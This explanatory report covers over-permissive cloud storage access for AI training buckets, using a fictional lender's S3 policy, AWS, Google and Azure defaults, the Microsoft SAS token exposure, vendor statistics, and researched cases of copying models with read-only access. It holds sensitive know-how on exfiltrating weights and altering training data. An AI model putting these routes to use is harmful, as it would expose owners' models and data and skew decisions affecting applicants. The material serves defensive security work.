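# Over-permissive access to AI training buckets: copied models, altered datasets and skewed outputs

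## What a training bucket holds and who decides access to it

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3, which is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Machine-learning teams keep nearly all their training materials and results in buckets, including the examples a model learns from, the scripts that prepare those examples, and the trained model itself, which is also a file. An access policy is a written rule that determines which principals may perform which actions on which files. A principal is whoever makes a request, whether a person, a program, a cloud service or an anonymous visitor.

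An over-permissive policy covers more principals, actions or files than the work needs. The pipeline runs equally well with the extra access, so nobody has a reason to notice it in daily work. The risk comes when an intruder or a disloyal employee gets hold of an identity that has this access. They can copy a model or the personal data behind it if the identity has extra read access, and delete or alter the training data if it has extra write access. A model that trains on altered data may make different decisions, and altering data for that purpose is usually called data poisoning. Datadog's *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets*, a rule in its monitoring product, flags custom models in Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for hosted models) that train on data from a public bucket, because outsiders could change or inject data there. Datadog reports no cases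 of this happening.

### One training run, from raw data to deployed model

A fictional lender trains a model to recommend approving or refusing loans. The training data contains 100,000 past decisions, of which 2,000 (2%) come from one district. Each row describes an application (income, debts, sum requested and district) and ends with the decision, approved or refused. This decision is the label, the answer the model learns to reproduce.

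The lender keeps everything in one bucket, `lender-ml`, under four prefixes: `data`, `code`, `checkpoints` and `models`. A prefix is the leading part of a file's name and works much like a folder. Access rules can refer to it. The table shows which identities need to read and write at each step of a training run.

| Step | Where it sits | Who needs to read it | Who needs to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
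| Raw data | `data` | The cleaning job | The export job from the loan database |
| Cleaned data | `data` | The labelling job and the training job | The cleaning job |
| Labels | `data` | The training job | The labelling job, in which staff check doubtful decisions |
| Pipeline scripts | `code` | The cleaning job and the training job | Engineers |
| Checkpoints | `checkpoints` | The training job, after an interruption | The training job |
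| Model artifact | `models` | The model server | The training job |
| Deployed model | The server's memory | The lender's loan software, by sending requests | The model server, when it loads the artifact |

Most of these identities belong to software rather than people. Amazon SageMaker AI, AWS's managed service for machine learning, runs notebooks, jobs and model servers under an execution role, an identity with its own permissions. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* describes how this works. A trust policy on the role lets SageMaker assume it. Whoever starts a job names a role in the request and needs a separate permission to pass that role to SageMaker. When the job opens its input files, S3 checks the role's permissions. An analyst who is not allowed to open the loan records directly can therefore still reach them through a job if she is allowed to pass a role that can read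 them.

The same documentation lists the S3 permissions that each kind of job needs. Training and processing jobs need to list the bucket and read and write files, while a model server needs only to list the bucket and read files. A notebook used to start training jobs and create models gets permission to list the bucket and read, write and delete files. None of the lists includes permission to change the bucket's policy.

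SageMaker passes training data to a job through channels. AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Provides Training Information* explains that a job with channels for training, validation and testing gets three directories inside its container, the sealed environment in which the training program runs. The data is separated this way only inside the job. If all three channels draw on `data`, a principal that can write there can change the test rows as well as the training rows, and the lender would then evaluate its model on altered test data.

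A long training run may stop before it finishes, for instance when AWS reclaims the discounted spare machines (Spot capacity) it runs on. The job therefore saves checkpoints, which are states of the unfinished model from which training can resume. AWS's *SageMaker AI environment variables and the default paths for training storage locations* lists separately what a job reads at the start, what it reads after a Spot restart, what it writes during training and what it writes at the end. Checkpoints are the only files in the lender's bucket that the training job both writes and later reads.

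When training ends, SageMaker copies the final model to the bucket as a single compressed archive, according to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*. This model artifact contains the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model together with its architecture, and usually some settings and sometimes code. The model server loads the archive when it starts and uses its own copy to answer loan requests, so a change to the file in `models` affects applicants only when a server next loads it.

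### How Amazon S3 decides a request

S3 refuses every request unless a policy allows it. AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks in draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. Only the account's root user, the owner's master login, starts with full access. For everyone else, AWS first checks all the policies that apply for an explicit deny, a statement that forbids the action. A single deny blocks the request, whatever the other policies allow. If there is none, AWS looks for a statement that allows the action.

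Permission can come from an identity policy, which belongs to a person or role and lists what that identity may do, or from a bucket policy, which belongs to the bucket and lists who may do what there. Both use the same policy language. According to AWS, the owner always attaches a bucket policy to the whole bucket, though its statements can apply to only particular files.

When the principal and the bucket belong to the same AWS account, one policy that allows the request is enough, unless a policy denies it. In an example from AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, a user called Carlos has an identity policy that gives him full access to a bucket bearing his user name and denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name. When he tries to save a file to his logs bucket by mistake, AWS refuses because of the deny. He then tries the right bucket, where his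 identity policy and the bucket policy both allow the request, though either alone would have been enough.

The lender's security staff cannot tell who has access to the loan records from the bucket policy alone, because any role in the account may have been given access through its own identity policy. A narrow allow in the bucket policy does not restrict a role that has a broad identity policy. Restricting that role requires a deny or an edit to the role itself.

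A request from another account must be allowed by both the principal's account and the account that owns the bucket. In AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, Carlos works under a role in one account and wants to use a production bucket in another. His role's policy allows every action on the files in that bucket, but the bucket policy allows him only to read, write, replicate and restore them. He can do only what both policies allow, so he can create and edit files but cannot delete any. If the lender hired an outside firm to clean its data, the same rule would apply to the firm's staff, and the lender's bucket policy would have to name them.

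Larger organisations can also set upper limits on access. Service control policies limit what the principals in an account may do, resource control policies limit what anyone may do to its resources, and a permissions boundary limits a single user or role. None of these grants access by itself. A permissions boundary also does not block everything outside it. Within one account, if a bucket policy allows access to a particular session of a role (one period of its use), AWS grants that access even if the role's permissions boundary does not include it, unless a policy explicitly denies it.

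Older buckets may also have an access control list (ACL), a short list of grants on a bucket or an individual file. ACLs matter mostly when another account has uploaded files. According to AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*, the uploading account owns such a file by default and can let others read it, although the bucket's owner can always delete the file or deny access to it. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation* describes a case in which the user, the file and the bucket belong to three different accounts. To get the file, the user needs permission from their own account and from the file's owner, and the bucket's owner must not have denied them access.

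Since April 2023, S3 has disabled ACLs and turned on a setting called Block Public Access for every new bucket (AWS, 2023). AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) specified that existing buckets would not change, so a bucket the lender created in 2019, for example, keeps whatever settings it had.

Block Public Access has four settings. The first rejects new ACLs that would open files to the public, and the second ignores any such ACLs already in place. The third rejects new bucket policies that would allow public access. The fourth restricts any bucket that already has a public policy to AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* defines a bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a named principal, a particular private network or a reasonably narrow range of internet addresses. One open statement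 makes the whole policy public. If a policy has separate statements admitting an AWS logging service, a partner's account and, by mistake, everybody, the fourth setting lets the logging service keep its access but blocks the partner until someone removes the mistaken statement.

Block Public Access leaves the underlying policies as they are, so a bucket with a public policy becomes public again as soon as someone turns the setting off. A user who can edit the bucket policy can give themselves permission to turn off the bucket's own setting, which is why AWS recommends applying it to the whole account. The setting blocks only public access, so it does not restrict a role in the lender's own account that can read and write far too much.

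### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud Storage also uses buckets. The owner grants a principal a "role", Google's term for a set of permissions, on one bucket or a whole project. A role granted on a project applies to every bucket in it. Jobs run under identities called service accounts. The public access prevention setting corresponds to Block Public Access.

In Microsoft Azure, the equivalent of a bucket is a container inside a storage account. Administrators assign roles on a container, on the storage account or on a larger unit that contains it, and jobs run under managed identities. Storage accounts also have keys that are not tied to a named person. By default, anyone with such a key can read and change everything in the account. The owner can forbid anonymous access for the whole storage account.

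All three providers also offer signed links. A signed link is a web address containing a cryptographic signature that gives anyone who has it access without a login, for a specified purpose and until a set time. S3 calls it a presigned URL and Google calls it a signed URL. Azure's version, the shared access signature (SAS) token, can cover anything from one file to an entire storage account and can include permission to write and delete. Because anyone can copy and forward a signed link, the list of named principals no longer shows everyone who has access.

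### What each permission means for a pipeline

S3 has well over a hundred actions, which AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* sorts into classes such as list, read and permissions management. Five kinds of permission matter most for a training bucket. The action descriptions follow AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*.

| Permission | S3 action | What it allows | What it means for the lender |
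|---|---|---|---|
| List | `s3:ListBucket` | Seeing the names of files, up to 1,000 per request | A map of the pipeline: which datasets exist and which model is newest |
| Read | `s3:GetObject` | Downloading a file | Copying the loan records or the finished model |
| Write | `s3:PutObject` | Uploading a file, including over an existing one | Changing labels, scripts, checkpoints or the model |
| Delete | `s3:DeleteObject`, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | Removing a file, or one particular stored version of it | Losing the training data, and with the second action the older versions too |
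| Change the policy | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | Replacing the bucket's access policy | Granting any of the other permissions to somebody else |

Some S3 permissions allow more than their names suggest. S3 uses the same action to create a file and to replace one, so a job allowed to add training rows as a new file under `data` can also overwrite the existing files there unless the lender adds a condition to prevent it. Copying a file to another bucket requires read permission at the source and write permission at the destination, so an intruder who owns the destination bucket needs only read access from the lender.

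If the lender encrypts its files with a key that it manages itself in AWS's key service, anyone reading them also needs permission to decrypt with that key. The training job must have that permission, so an intruder who takes over the job's role gets it too.

### The lender's policy, line by line

The lender's engineers wanted a pipeline that worked, and they gave one execution role to the notebooks, the cleaning and labelling jobs, the training job and the model server. The role has this identity policy:

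```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml",
        "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` refers to the October 2012 edition of AWS's policy language. It is unrelated to when the lender wrote the policy.

`Statement` contains the list of rules, here just one, and `Effect` makes it an allow rule. Since the policy has no deny rule, it cannot remove any access that another policy grants.

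Most of the excess is in `Action`. The asterisk stands for every S3 action, so the role has all five permissions in the table and many more. It can turn off the storage of old versions and remove the bucket's own Block Public Access setting. A sample read-write policy from AWS allows four actions: list, read, write and delete. Even those are too many for the lender's model server, which only needs to read one archive.

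The first `Resource` line names the bucket itself, for actions such as listing its files and changing its policy. The line ending in `/*` covers every file in the bucket. AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3* gives a narrower form that covers a single prefix, which here would be `lender-ml/models/*`. The engineers did not use it, so the four prefixes organize the files but don't limit access.

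An identity policy has no `Principal` line because it applies to whoever holds the identity. For a role, that means any code running under it, including a script someone has tampered with or a notebook an employee left open.

Nothing else in the lender's account limits this access. The bucket policy is empty, and because the role and the bucket are in the same account, the role's own policy is enough. If the lender had turned on Block Public Access for the whole account, the role could not make the bucket public, because its policy covers only this bucket and would not let it change the account's settings. It could still write a bucket policy that admits one named outside account, because S3 does not count a grant to a fixed principal as public. The model server only has to load one file and answer loan requests, but it can rewrite all 100,000 past decisions, or only the 2,000 from the one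 district.

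## How bucket policies become too broad, and how often they do

The lender's engineers typed `s3:*` into their policy themselves, but many teams never write a policy for their notebooks or training jobs. They accept a role that a cloud provider or software package creates, and whoever designed that role had to pick its permissions without knowing which buckets the team would use.

### Default roles from the cloud provider

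A team that wants to use notebooks in SageMaker AI first creates a domain, a workspace with its own users, storage and settings. AWS offers a longer setup for organisations and a quick one for a single user, and the quick one automatically creates an execution role. *Shadow Roles*, published in 2025 by the cloud security company Aqua Security, reports that this role could list, read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account, including buckets unrelated to machine learning.

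The policy's resource line was `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which covers every bucket, so the role allowed far fewer actions than the lender's but did not limit them to particular buckets. If the lender's analysts had used quick setup, a script in one of their notebooks could have opened the payroll bucket too, unless a policy explicitly denied it.

Another security vendor, SentinelOne, demonstrates this from inside a notebook in *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*. Its researchers listed all the buckets in the account and downloaded files belonging to a different SageMaker domain, as well as Terraform state files, which record how a company has set up its cloud systems. SentinelOne includes deleting files among the role's permissions, but Aqua Security does not. The difference is small in a bucket that keeps no older versions of files, because a role that can write can replace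 a file with an empty one.

The permission to reach every bucket came from AmazonSageMaker-ExecutionPolicy, which the quick setup attached to the role alongside AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The excess was easy to miss because an auditor would naturally suspect the policy with "FullAccess" in its name first. AWS documents that AmazonSageMakerFullAccess does not give unrestricted access to S3 and supports only buckets and files with particular SageMaker tags.

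AmazonSageMakerFullAccess can still give its holder indirect access to other people's buckets, because it lets the holder pass SageMaker any role in the account that trusts the service. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) explains how a notebook user in one domain could use this permission to start a second notebook under another domain's role and work with that role's data. A narrow S3 policy on the first role would not prevent this. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess is also common outside the quick setup, since the AWS console attaches it automatically when a user creates a SageMaker execution role there, according to AWS.

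After Aqua Security reported its findings, AWS limited the quick-setup role to the buckets that the setup creates. It also cut back the default roles of Glue, its data-preparation service, and EMR, its service for processing very large datasets. Both had included AmazonS3FullAccess, a ready-made policy that allows every S3 action on every bucket. AWS maintained that the services were operating as expected, but it emailed affected customers to tell them to narrow their existing roles.

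SentinelOne notes that the narrower SageMaker policy applies only to new roles, and that older ones keep their broad permissions until customers edit them. AWS may have left this to customers because narrowing the older roles centrally would have broken any pipeline that relied on a bucket outside the setup. A team that created its domain before the change and overlooked the email still runs notebooks that can read and write every bucket in the account.

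Google Cloud has a similar problem with a different origin. Its notebook service, Vertex AI Workbench, runs each notebook on a virtual machine from Compute Engine, Google's computer rental service. Unless the user picks another identity, the notebook runs under Compute Engine's default service account, so it gets permissions that Google chose for general-purpose machines. In many projects this account has the Editor role, which allows changes to most of what the project contains.

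The security company Tenable calls this pattern "Jenga", after the block-stacking game, because a provider builds one service on top of another and the upper one inherits the lower one's defaults. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025) reports that 77% of the organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench had at least one notebook running under the default account. As worded, this figure may include organisations that had already reduced the account's permissions.

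### Open-source tools with full storage access built in

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work over many computers. When it runs on AWS, it creates a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`, and Aqua Security found AmazonS3FullAccess written into Ray's source code as that role's storage policy. The role can take every storage action, as the lender's can, on every bucket, as the quick-setup role could. It could also turn off Block Public Access for the whole account. An intruder who took over one machine in a Ray cluster would get the same access.

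Aqua Security attributes such roles to convenience, since full access lets the tool work at once without users having to name the buckets it needs. People who maintain these tools also hear complaints when a role has too few permissions and a job fails, but excess permissions cause no visible trouble.

Aqua Security wrote to the Ray project's security team and had received no reply when it published. A prompt code fix would still have left the existing roles in place, as happened with SageMaker. Ray's maintainers also could not have emailed everyone affected, because anybody can download the software without leaving an address. Researchers found the SageMaker and Ray problems by examining and testing the roles, and Aqua Security reports no real attack that used those roles.

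### Sharing links

In July 2020 a Microsoft employee working on open-source AI models put a storage link in a public GitHub repository. The repository contained image-recognition code and instructions for downloading the models from that link. The link included a SAS token, which is how Azure makes signed links. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found it in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage.

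Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes an access token that should have covered a few model files but covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data. The token gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone with the link could delete or overwrite files. Those files included the models that a public repository offered for download, in a format that can run code when loaded.

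The token was also valid for too long. It was originally due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day somebody changed the expiry to 6 October 2051. The most likely explanation is that the link stopped working and an employee chose a distant date to avoid having to renew it again. Microsoft invalidated the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it and nearly three years after the link first appeared.

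Microsoft (2023) gave a milder account of the exposure. It described backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues, and concluded that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Wiz counted over 30,000 Teams messages from 359 employees and found passwords to Microsoft services and secret keys in the backups, which Microsoft's statement does not mention. Neither company reports that anyone with bad intentions used the link. Past use of the link would be hard to trace, because an owner has to turn on detailed logs for each storage account separately.

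The two companies also disagree about the cause. Microsoft said that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature was at fault, and that people must handle tokens like any other secret. Wiz argued that the feature makes such mistakes hard to see. A user's browser signs this kind of token with the storage account's key, so Azure records no event when somebody creates one and keeps no list of existing tokens. The account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. To cancel a token, the owner has to replace the key, which also cancels every other token signed with it.

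Both positions are reasonable, since the token gave exactly the access its creator had selected. Wiz's point better explains why the exposure lasted so long. The link did not appear in the owner's ordinary view of who has access, and someone could discover it only where the employee had published it.

Microsoft regularly rescans all the public repositories of its own organisations, and it acknowledged that this system had detected the link. The alert was wrongly marked as a false positive, which Microsoft traced to an unspecified fault that it has since fixed. It also widened the GitHub scanning rule it supplies, which had looked for links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. The rule now also flags tokens with excessive rights or lifetimes.

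Microsoft has made the same kind of mistake outside AI. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes an over-permissive SAS token that granted read, write, delete and list permissions and was connected with downloads of PC Manager, a Microsoft utility for Windows.

### Wildcards and temporary grants that nobody removes

When a new job fails with an access error, the quickest fix is to put an asterisk in the policy. Once the job runs, nothing prompts anyone to check which permissions it used. The asterisk may also end up in a template. Aqua Security shows an example file for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written configuration. The policy in the file allows reading and writing in every bucket in the account, and everyone who reuses the file gets a role with the same access. If an administrator narrows the policy by hand but doesn't change the file, Terraform will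 normally restore the asterisk the next time it runs.

Grants meant to be temporary last for a similar reason. When the Microsoft link expired, someone extended it by 30 years. Most roles and access keys have no expiry date, so they remain until someone decides they are no longer needed.

Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) puts the share of unused roles at 73% for SageMaker and 70% for Bedrock agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. According to the summary of the full report, Tenable (2026), these are default execution roles, and on average 49% of identities with administrator-level rights had gone unused for 90 days. An unused role does no damage by itself, but it keeps its permissions, and anyone allowed to pass it to SageMaker can start a job under it.

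Tenable (2026) found that 65% of organisations had unused or long-unchanged keys belonging to identities with high-risk permissions. This is down from the 84% it reported for 2024, so some organisations seem to be removing or replacing old keys.

In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) searched publicly accessible buckets for working passwords and keys and notified the owners. Some owners closed the bucket but left the leaked key valid, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. The paper also cites Toyota, whose database keys were in a public GitHub repository from December 2017 to September 2022 and could have given access to the personal information of 296,019 customers.

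### Tenable's figures for AI training buckets

The figures specific to AI training buckets come from Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*. Tenable analysed data that its security products collected from customers' AWS, Azure and Google Cloud environments between December 2022 and November 2024. Its headline numbers have circulated in shortened form, and the full definitions are narrower. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) quotes most of them.

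| Share | What the organisations had | Which organisations Tenable counted |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | At least one training bucket without Block Public Access | Those that had configured Bedrock training buckets |
| 5% | At least one "overly-permissive" training bucket | Those that had configured Bedrock |
| 77% | At least one notebook under the default Compute Engine account | Those that had set up Vertex AI Workbench |
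| 90.5% | At least one notebook instance with root access | Those that had configured SageMaker |

Tenable's press release, *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025), dropped some of these limits. It applied the 14% to organisations using Bedrock, although many of them never train their own model and so have no training bucket to protect. It also gave the 77% as a share of "organizations" in general. Tenable (2025) found that 20% of its Google Cloud users had configured Vertex AI Workbench, so the notebooks in question belong to roughly 15% of all its Google Cloud users. A quarter of its AWS users had configured SageMaker, so the 90.5% comes to about 23% of all its AWS users.

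Every figure in the table counts organisations with at least one case. A company with 200 training buckets and a single lapse counts the same as a company whose only bucket is wide open, and large companies have more chances to be counted. Neither the press release nor AWSInsider gives the number of organisations in the sample. The organisations were all customers of a security vendor, so they may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they had problems.

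The 14.3% is the figure most open to misreading, because it can include organisations whose buckets are not public. Tenable's press release describes these organisations as ones that "do not explicitly block public access". If the lender turned Block Public Access off for `lender-ml`, S3 would still refuse a stranger's request because the bucket policy is empty. The lender would still belong in the 14.3% if it trained Bedrock models from that bucket. It would only have lost protection against a later mistake, such as an engineer adding a statement that lets everybody read.

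In April 2023, about four months into Tenable's collection period, S3 began turning the setting on by default for new buckets but left existing ones unchanged. A training bucket without the setting is therefore either an old one that nobody has updated or a newer one on which somebody turned it off. Tenable's figure does not separate the two. The second is more worrying because it suggests that someone wanted outside access. Some of the buckets may also have been protected by the account-wide setting, if Tenable checked only the setting on the bucket itself.

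The 5% is closer to the subject of over-permissive policies, but it is harder to interpret. The passages AWSInsider quotes do not include Tenable's test for an overly permissive bucket, so it is unclear whether a policy like the lender's would have failed it. The lender's excess permissions are all in the role, so a test of bucket policies alone would have passed it. The two percentages also have different denominators, so they do not show whether the 5% is a subset of the 14.3%. Tenable's later blog post, *The AI Security Dilemma*, claimed that training buckets "often" had overly permissive access policies, but one organisation in twenty is weak support for "often".

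The 90.5% figure concerns a different risk, root access, which means administrator rights on the machine that runs a notebook. SageMaker gives notebook users this access by default. Someone with root access can change any file on that machine and install software, which makes a compromised notebook more dangerous. Root access doesn't broaden any bucket policy or expand what the notebook may do in S3, which depends on the execution role.

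Tenable's new edition, published in February 2026, used data from April to October 2025, with some AI findings running to December, according to Voice&Data's *Tenable report warns of growing AI exposure gap in cloud environments*. Its main AI finding is that 18% of organisations had roles with excessive permissions, rated critical or high, that AWS's AI services could assume. For critical permissions alone, the share was 13%. The 2025 figures measured buckets rather than roles, so comparing 18% with 5% doesn't show that things have got worse. The new figure is closer to the lender's situation, where a role also has excessive permissions. The edition's headline findings include no new figure for training buckets.

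### Counts of public buckets

Other researchers have counted buckets that anyone on the internet can open. The largest recent count is in *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), a study for the company Mysterium VPN. Zukas found 535,480 publicly listable buckets, holding 19.6 billion files, on Amazon S3, Google Cloud, Azure, DigitalOcean and Alibaba. More than two-thirds of the buckets were on Amazon S3. Zukas used data from an existing, unnamed index as it stood on 25 March 2026.

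Zukas counted file names and types without opening any files, and found 685,047 files of types that usually hold passwords or keys. The study does not identify which of the 535,480 buckets belong to machine-learning teams, so the number of training buckets among them is unknown. "Publicly listable" means that a stranger can see the names of the files in a bucket. S3 grants listing and reading separately, so some of these buckets may not allow downloads, and the count would miss buckets that allow downloads but not listing.

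Mysterium VPN sells a service that it presents as an alternative to centralised systems, and the study blames centralised storage for the exposures. Zukas also writes that open buckets are accumulating faster than owners clean them up. A single snapshot cannot show that, and the academic evidence gives reason to doubt that such counts measure growth at all. El Yadmani and colleagues took four successive totals from GrayhatWarfare, a service that searches for open buckets and indexes their files:

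| Date of the index | Open buckets found | Of these, on AWS | Of these, on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 647,673 | 375,451 | 163,424 |
| September 2023 | 416,693 | 315,941 | 44,089 |
| November 2023 | 441,854 | 311,960 | 72,484 |
| January 2024 | 453,296 | 316,180 | 74,132 |

The total fell by more than a third in about ten weeks, and the Google Cloud figure by almost three-quarters. The paper found no pattern in the changes. Some owners close their buckets between scans and new open buckets appear, but the index also removes entries on request, even if the bucket is still open. The 2026 count of 535,480 is within this range and also includes another provider, Alibaba.

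Nobody knows how many buckets are open. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) explains that there is no public list of S3 bucket names, so an outsider must guess a bucket's exact name to find out whether it exists. Any index therefore depends on how well its operators guess. El Yadmani and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which GrayhatWarfare had indexed 37,000 open AWS buckets and the researchers' own system found 190,000 more.

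Attackers can also find buckets by guessing their names. The APNIC article describes an experiment in which researchers at two Californian universities set up hundreds of decoy buckets with varied names and contents and recorded who visited. Buckets named after companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws drew more uninvited traffic than buckets named after other companies. Some visitors had malicious intent, read the sensitive-looking files and understood what they had found. Of all the evidence on how often buckets are exposed, this comes closest to showing that attackers exploit the exposure, although the buckets were decoys and nobody lost real data.

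Many public buckets are public on purpose, for example to supply the images on a website. ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* covers a separate Tenable study from 2025, which found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage. Tenable says the data came from October 2024 to March 2025. El Yadmani and colleagues searched the open buckets in the January 2024 index for ten file types that often contain passwords or keys, then checked whether the credentials still worked. They tested only the kinds of credentials that they could check without intruding on anyone's systems. They confirmed 215 working credentials and reported 160 to the owners they could identify, and 95 cases were then fixed. They call their result a lower bound, but 215 tested credentials is still far fewer than 685,047 file names, which shows how much a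 study's count depends on whether it looks inside the files.

All these scans examine buckets from the outside, so they miss most of the causes described above. The Microsoft storage account was private, so a search for public containers would have missed it during the nearly three years in which anyone with the link could rewrite its models. The SageMaker and Ray roles give access to identities inside an account and do not make its buckets public. Only someone who can view the account's own policies, such as its owner or a vendor like Tenable, can measure that kind of excess access. Tenable's published figures do not include the number of training buckets that a notebook or model server could alter. The lender's bucket would not appear in any public scan, but its role might count towards Tenable's 18%, depending on how Tenable rates full control of a single bucket.

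## What read access gives away: models and training data

The lender's model server needs to read one file, the model artifact in `models`. Anyone else who can read that file can copy it and run the lender's model on their own computer. S3 checks permissions only when a principal requests the file, so narrowing the policy later prevents further copying but doesn't affect copies already made.

### From a copied file to a working model

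For a large language model, the weights and settings in an artifact are usually separate files. Bedrock can run language models that customers trained elsewhere, and AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* lists the minimum files Bedrock needs, which a thief would also need to run a copied model.

| File | What it holds | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in `.safetensors` files | The learned numbers | There is no model to run |
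| `config.json` | Settings such as the number of layers and the context length | The thief can infer much of it from the shapes of the weight tables |
| Three tokenizer files | The rules for cutting text into pieces and numbering them | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |

Often only the weights are secret, because a company that fine-tunes an openly published model (continues training it on the company's own data) normally keeps using that model's settings and tokenizer, which anyone can download.

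A thief could upload the copied files to their own bucket and import them into Bedrock under their own account. Bedrock automatically detects the model's architecture if it is a supported one, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen. AWS tells customers to comply with the model's licence, but its documented import procedure doesn't require proof of ownership. The thief could also run the model on a rented machine using free software.

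The lender's model works on rows of numbers, so it has no tokenizer, but the cleaning script in `code` does a similar job. Suppose the script divides incomes by 1,000, fills in missing debts with an average and gives each district a number. Someone who feeds raw incomes to the copied model will get worthless recommendations, because every applicant will look a thousand times richer. The lender's policy covers the whole bucket, so whoever copies the artifact through that role can take the script too. A thief who could read only `models` would have to guess at these steps, unless the lender had packed the code into the artifact.

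### Copying models from SageMaker and Vertex AI

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* demonstrates that read-only permissions are enough to steal a model from SageMaker. He works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to simulate attacks on their systems. The TROOPERS conference programme lists his talk on the research, *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), for 26 June 2025.

In one scenario, an intruder finds AWS keys in a company's public GitLab account. The keys carry two of AWS's ready-made policies, AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess and AmazonSageMakerReadOnly. A toolkit from Hawkins's team uses the SageMaker permission to list the registered models and find where the chosen one is stored, then uses the S3 permission to download all of that model's files.

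The two policies Hawkins calls the minimum privileges required are the minimum only for this route. The SageMaker policy helps the intruder find the file, but in the lender's bucket, listing `models` would do the same. AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess covers every bucket in an account, but the intruder needs only one file. An intruder with a role that can only list and read `lender-ml` could therefore copy the model.

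Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues carried out the scenarios in his article during paid engagements for clients, though he names no clients and doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded. In another scenario, a data scientist's notebook contained the password to the company's server for MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking trained models, and the password was enough to download models. IBM's earlier work, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, covers copying models and training data from Azure Machine Learning with a compromised user's access.

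The Google Cloud case involved a flaw in the service itself. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published *ModeLeak* in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024). It describes an experiment on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. When a customer deploys a model there, Google runs it in a separate project that it manages for the customer. The researchers deployed a doctored model in their own test environment, and when the model started, it gave them control of the machine it ran on.

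The machine's service account had read-only permissions. The researchers tried to create, change and delete things with it and failed, but they could list and copy the storage buckets in the managed project. Those buckets held every model that their test project had deployed. Google's console had greyed out the export button for one fine-tuned language model, but the account could still read the bucket containing the files that fine-tuning had produced.

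Those files were adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an unchanged base model. An adapter doesn't work without its base model. A thief can download the base if it is an open model and so have a complete copy, but if Google keeps the base private, the thief has only the customer's additions and not the far larger base model. Unit 42 argues that attackers could use stolen adapters to replicate a company's tuning, but it describes no test of running one outside Google's platform.

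The researchers also found that permission to start a custom training job let them act as a Google service account that could read, write and delete data in every bucket in the customer's project. According to Unit 42, Google has since fixed both problems.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the bytes used to store each one, and the speed of the connection:

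time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

| What the thief copies | Calculation | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB | About 19 minutes |
| Checkpoint of the same model with optimizer state | 70 billion × 12 bytes | 840 GB | About 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Fine-tuning adapter for a model of that size | 84 million × 2 bytes | 168 MB | 1.3 seconds |
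| The lender's loan records | 100,000 rows × 200 bytes | 20 MB | 0.2 seconds |

The times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. An intruder who copies the data straight into their own bucket in the same cloud doesn't use their internet connection and may finish sooner.

The optimizer state is the data a training program keeps to decide how far to adjust each weight. The widely used Adam method stores two running averages per weight. If the program stores the weight and both averages at 4 bytes each, they take up 12 bytes per weight, six times the size of a finished model stored at 2 bytes per weight. The optimizer state is useful for continuing the training, but a thief who only wants to run the model can leave it behind if it is in a separate file.

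The adapter figure assumes a model with 80 layers, each with four 8,192 × 8,192 tables of numbers to adjust. Storing a full set of changes to one table would take about 67 million numbers. A common kind of adapter instead stores the changes as two thin tables, here 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192, which together hold 262,144 numbers. For all 320 tables, that comes to about 84 million numbers.

An 840 GB transfer may stand out on a network that normally carries much less, whereas a 168 MB transfer looks like any other download. SageMaker copies checkpoints to S3 uncompressed during training, according to AWS, so someone who can read `checkpoints` may be able to take an unfinished model days before the final one exists.

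### Imitating a model through its query interface

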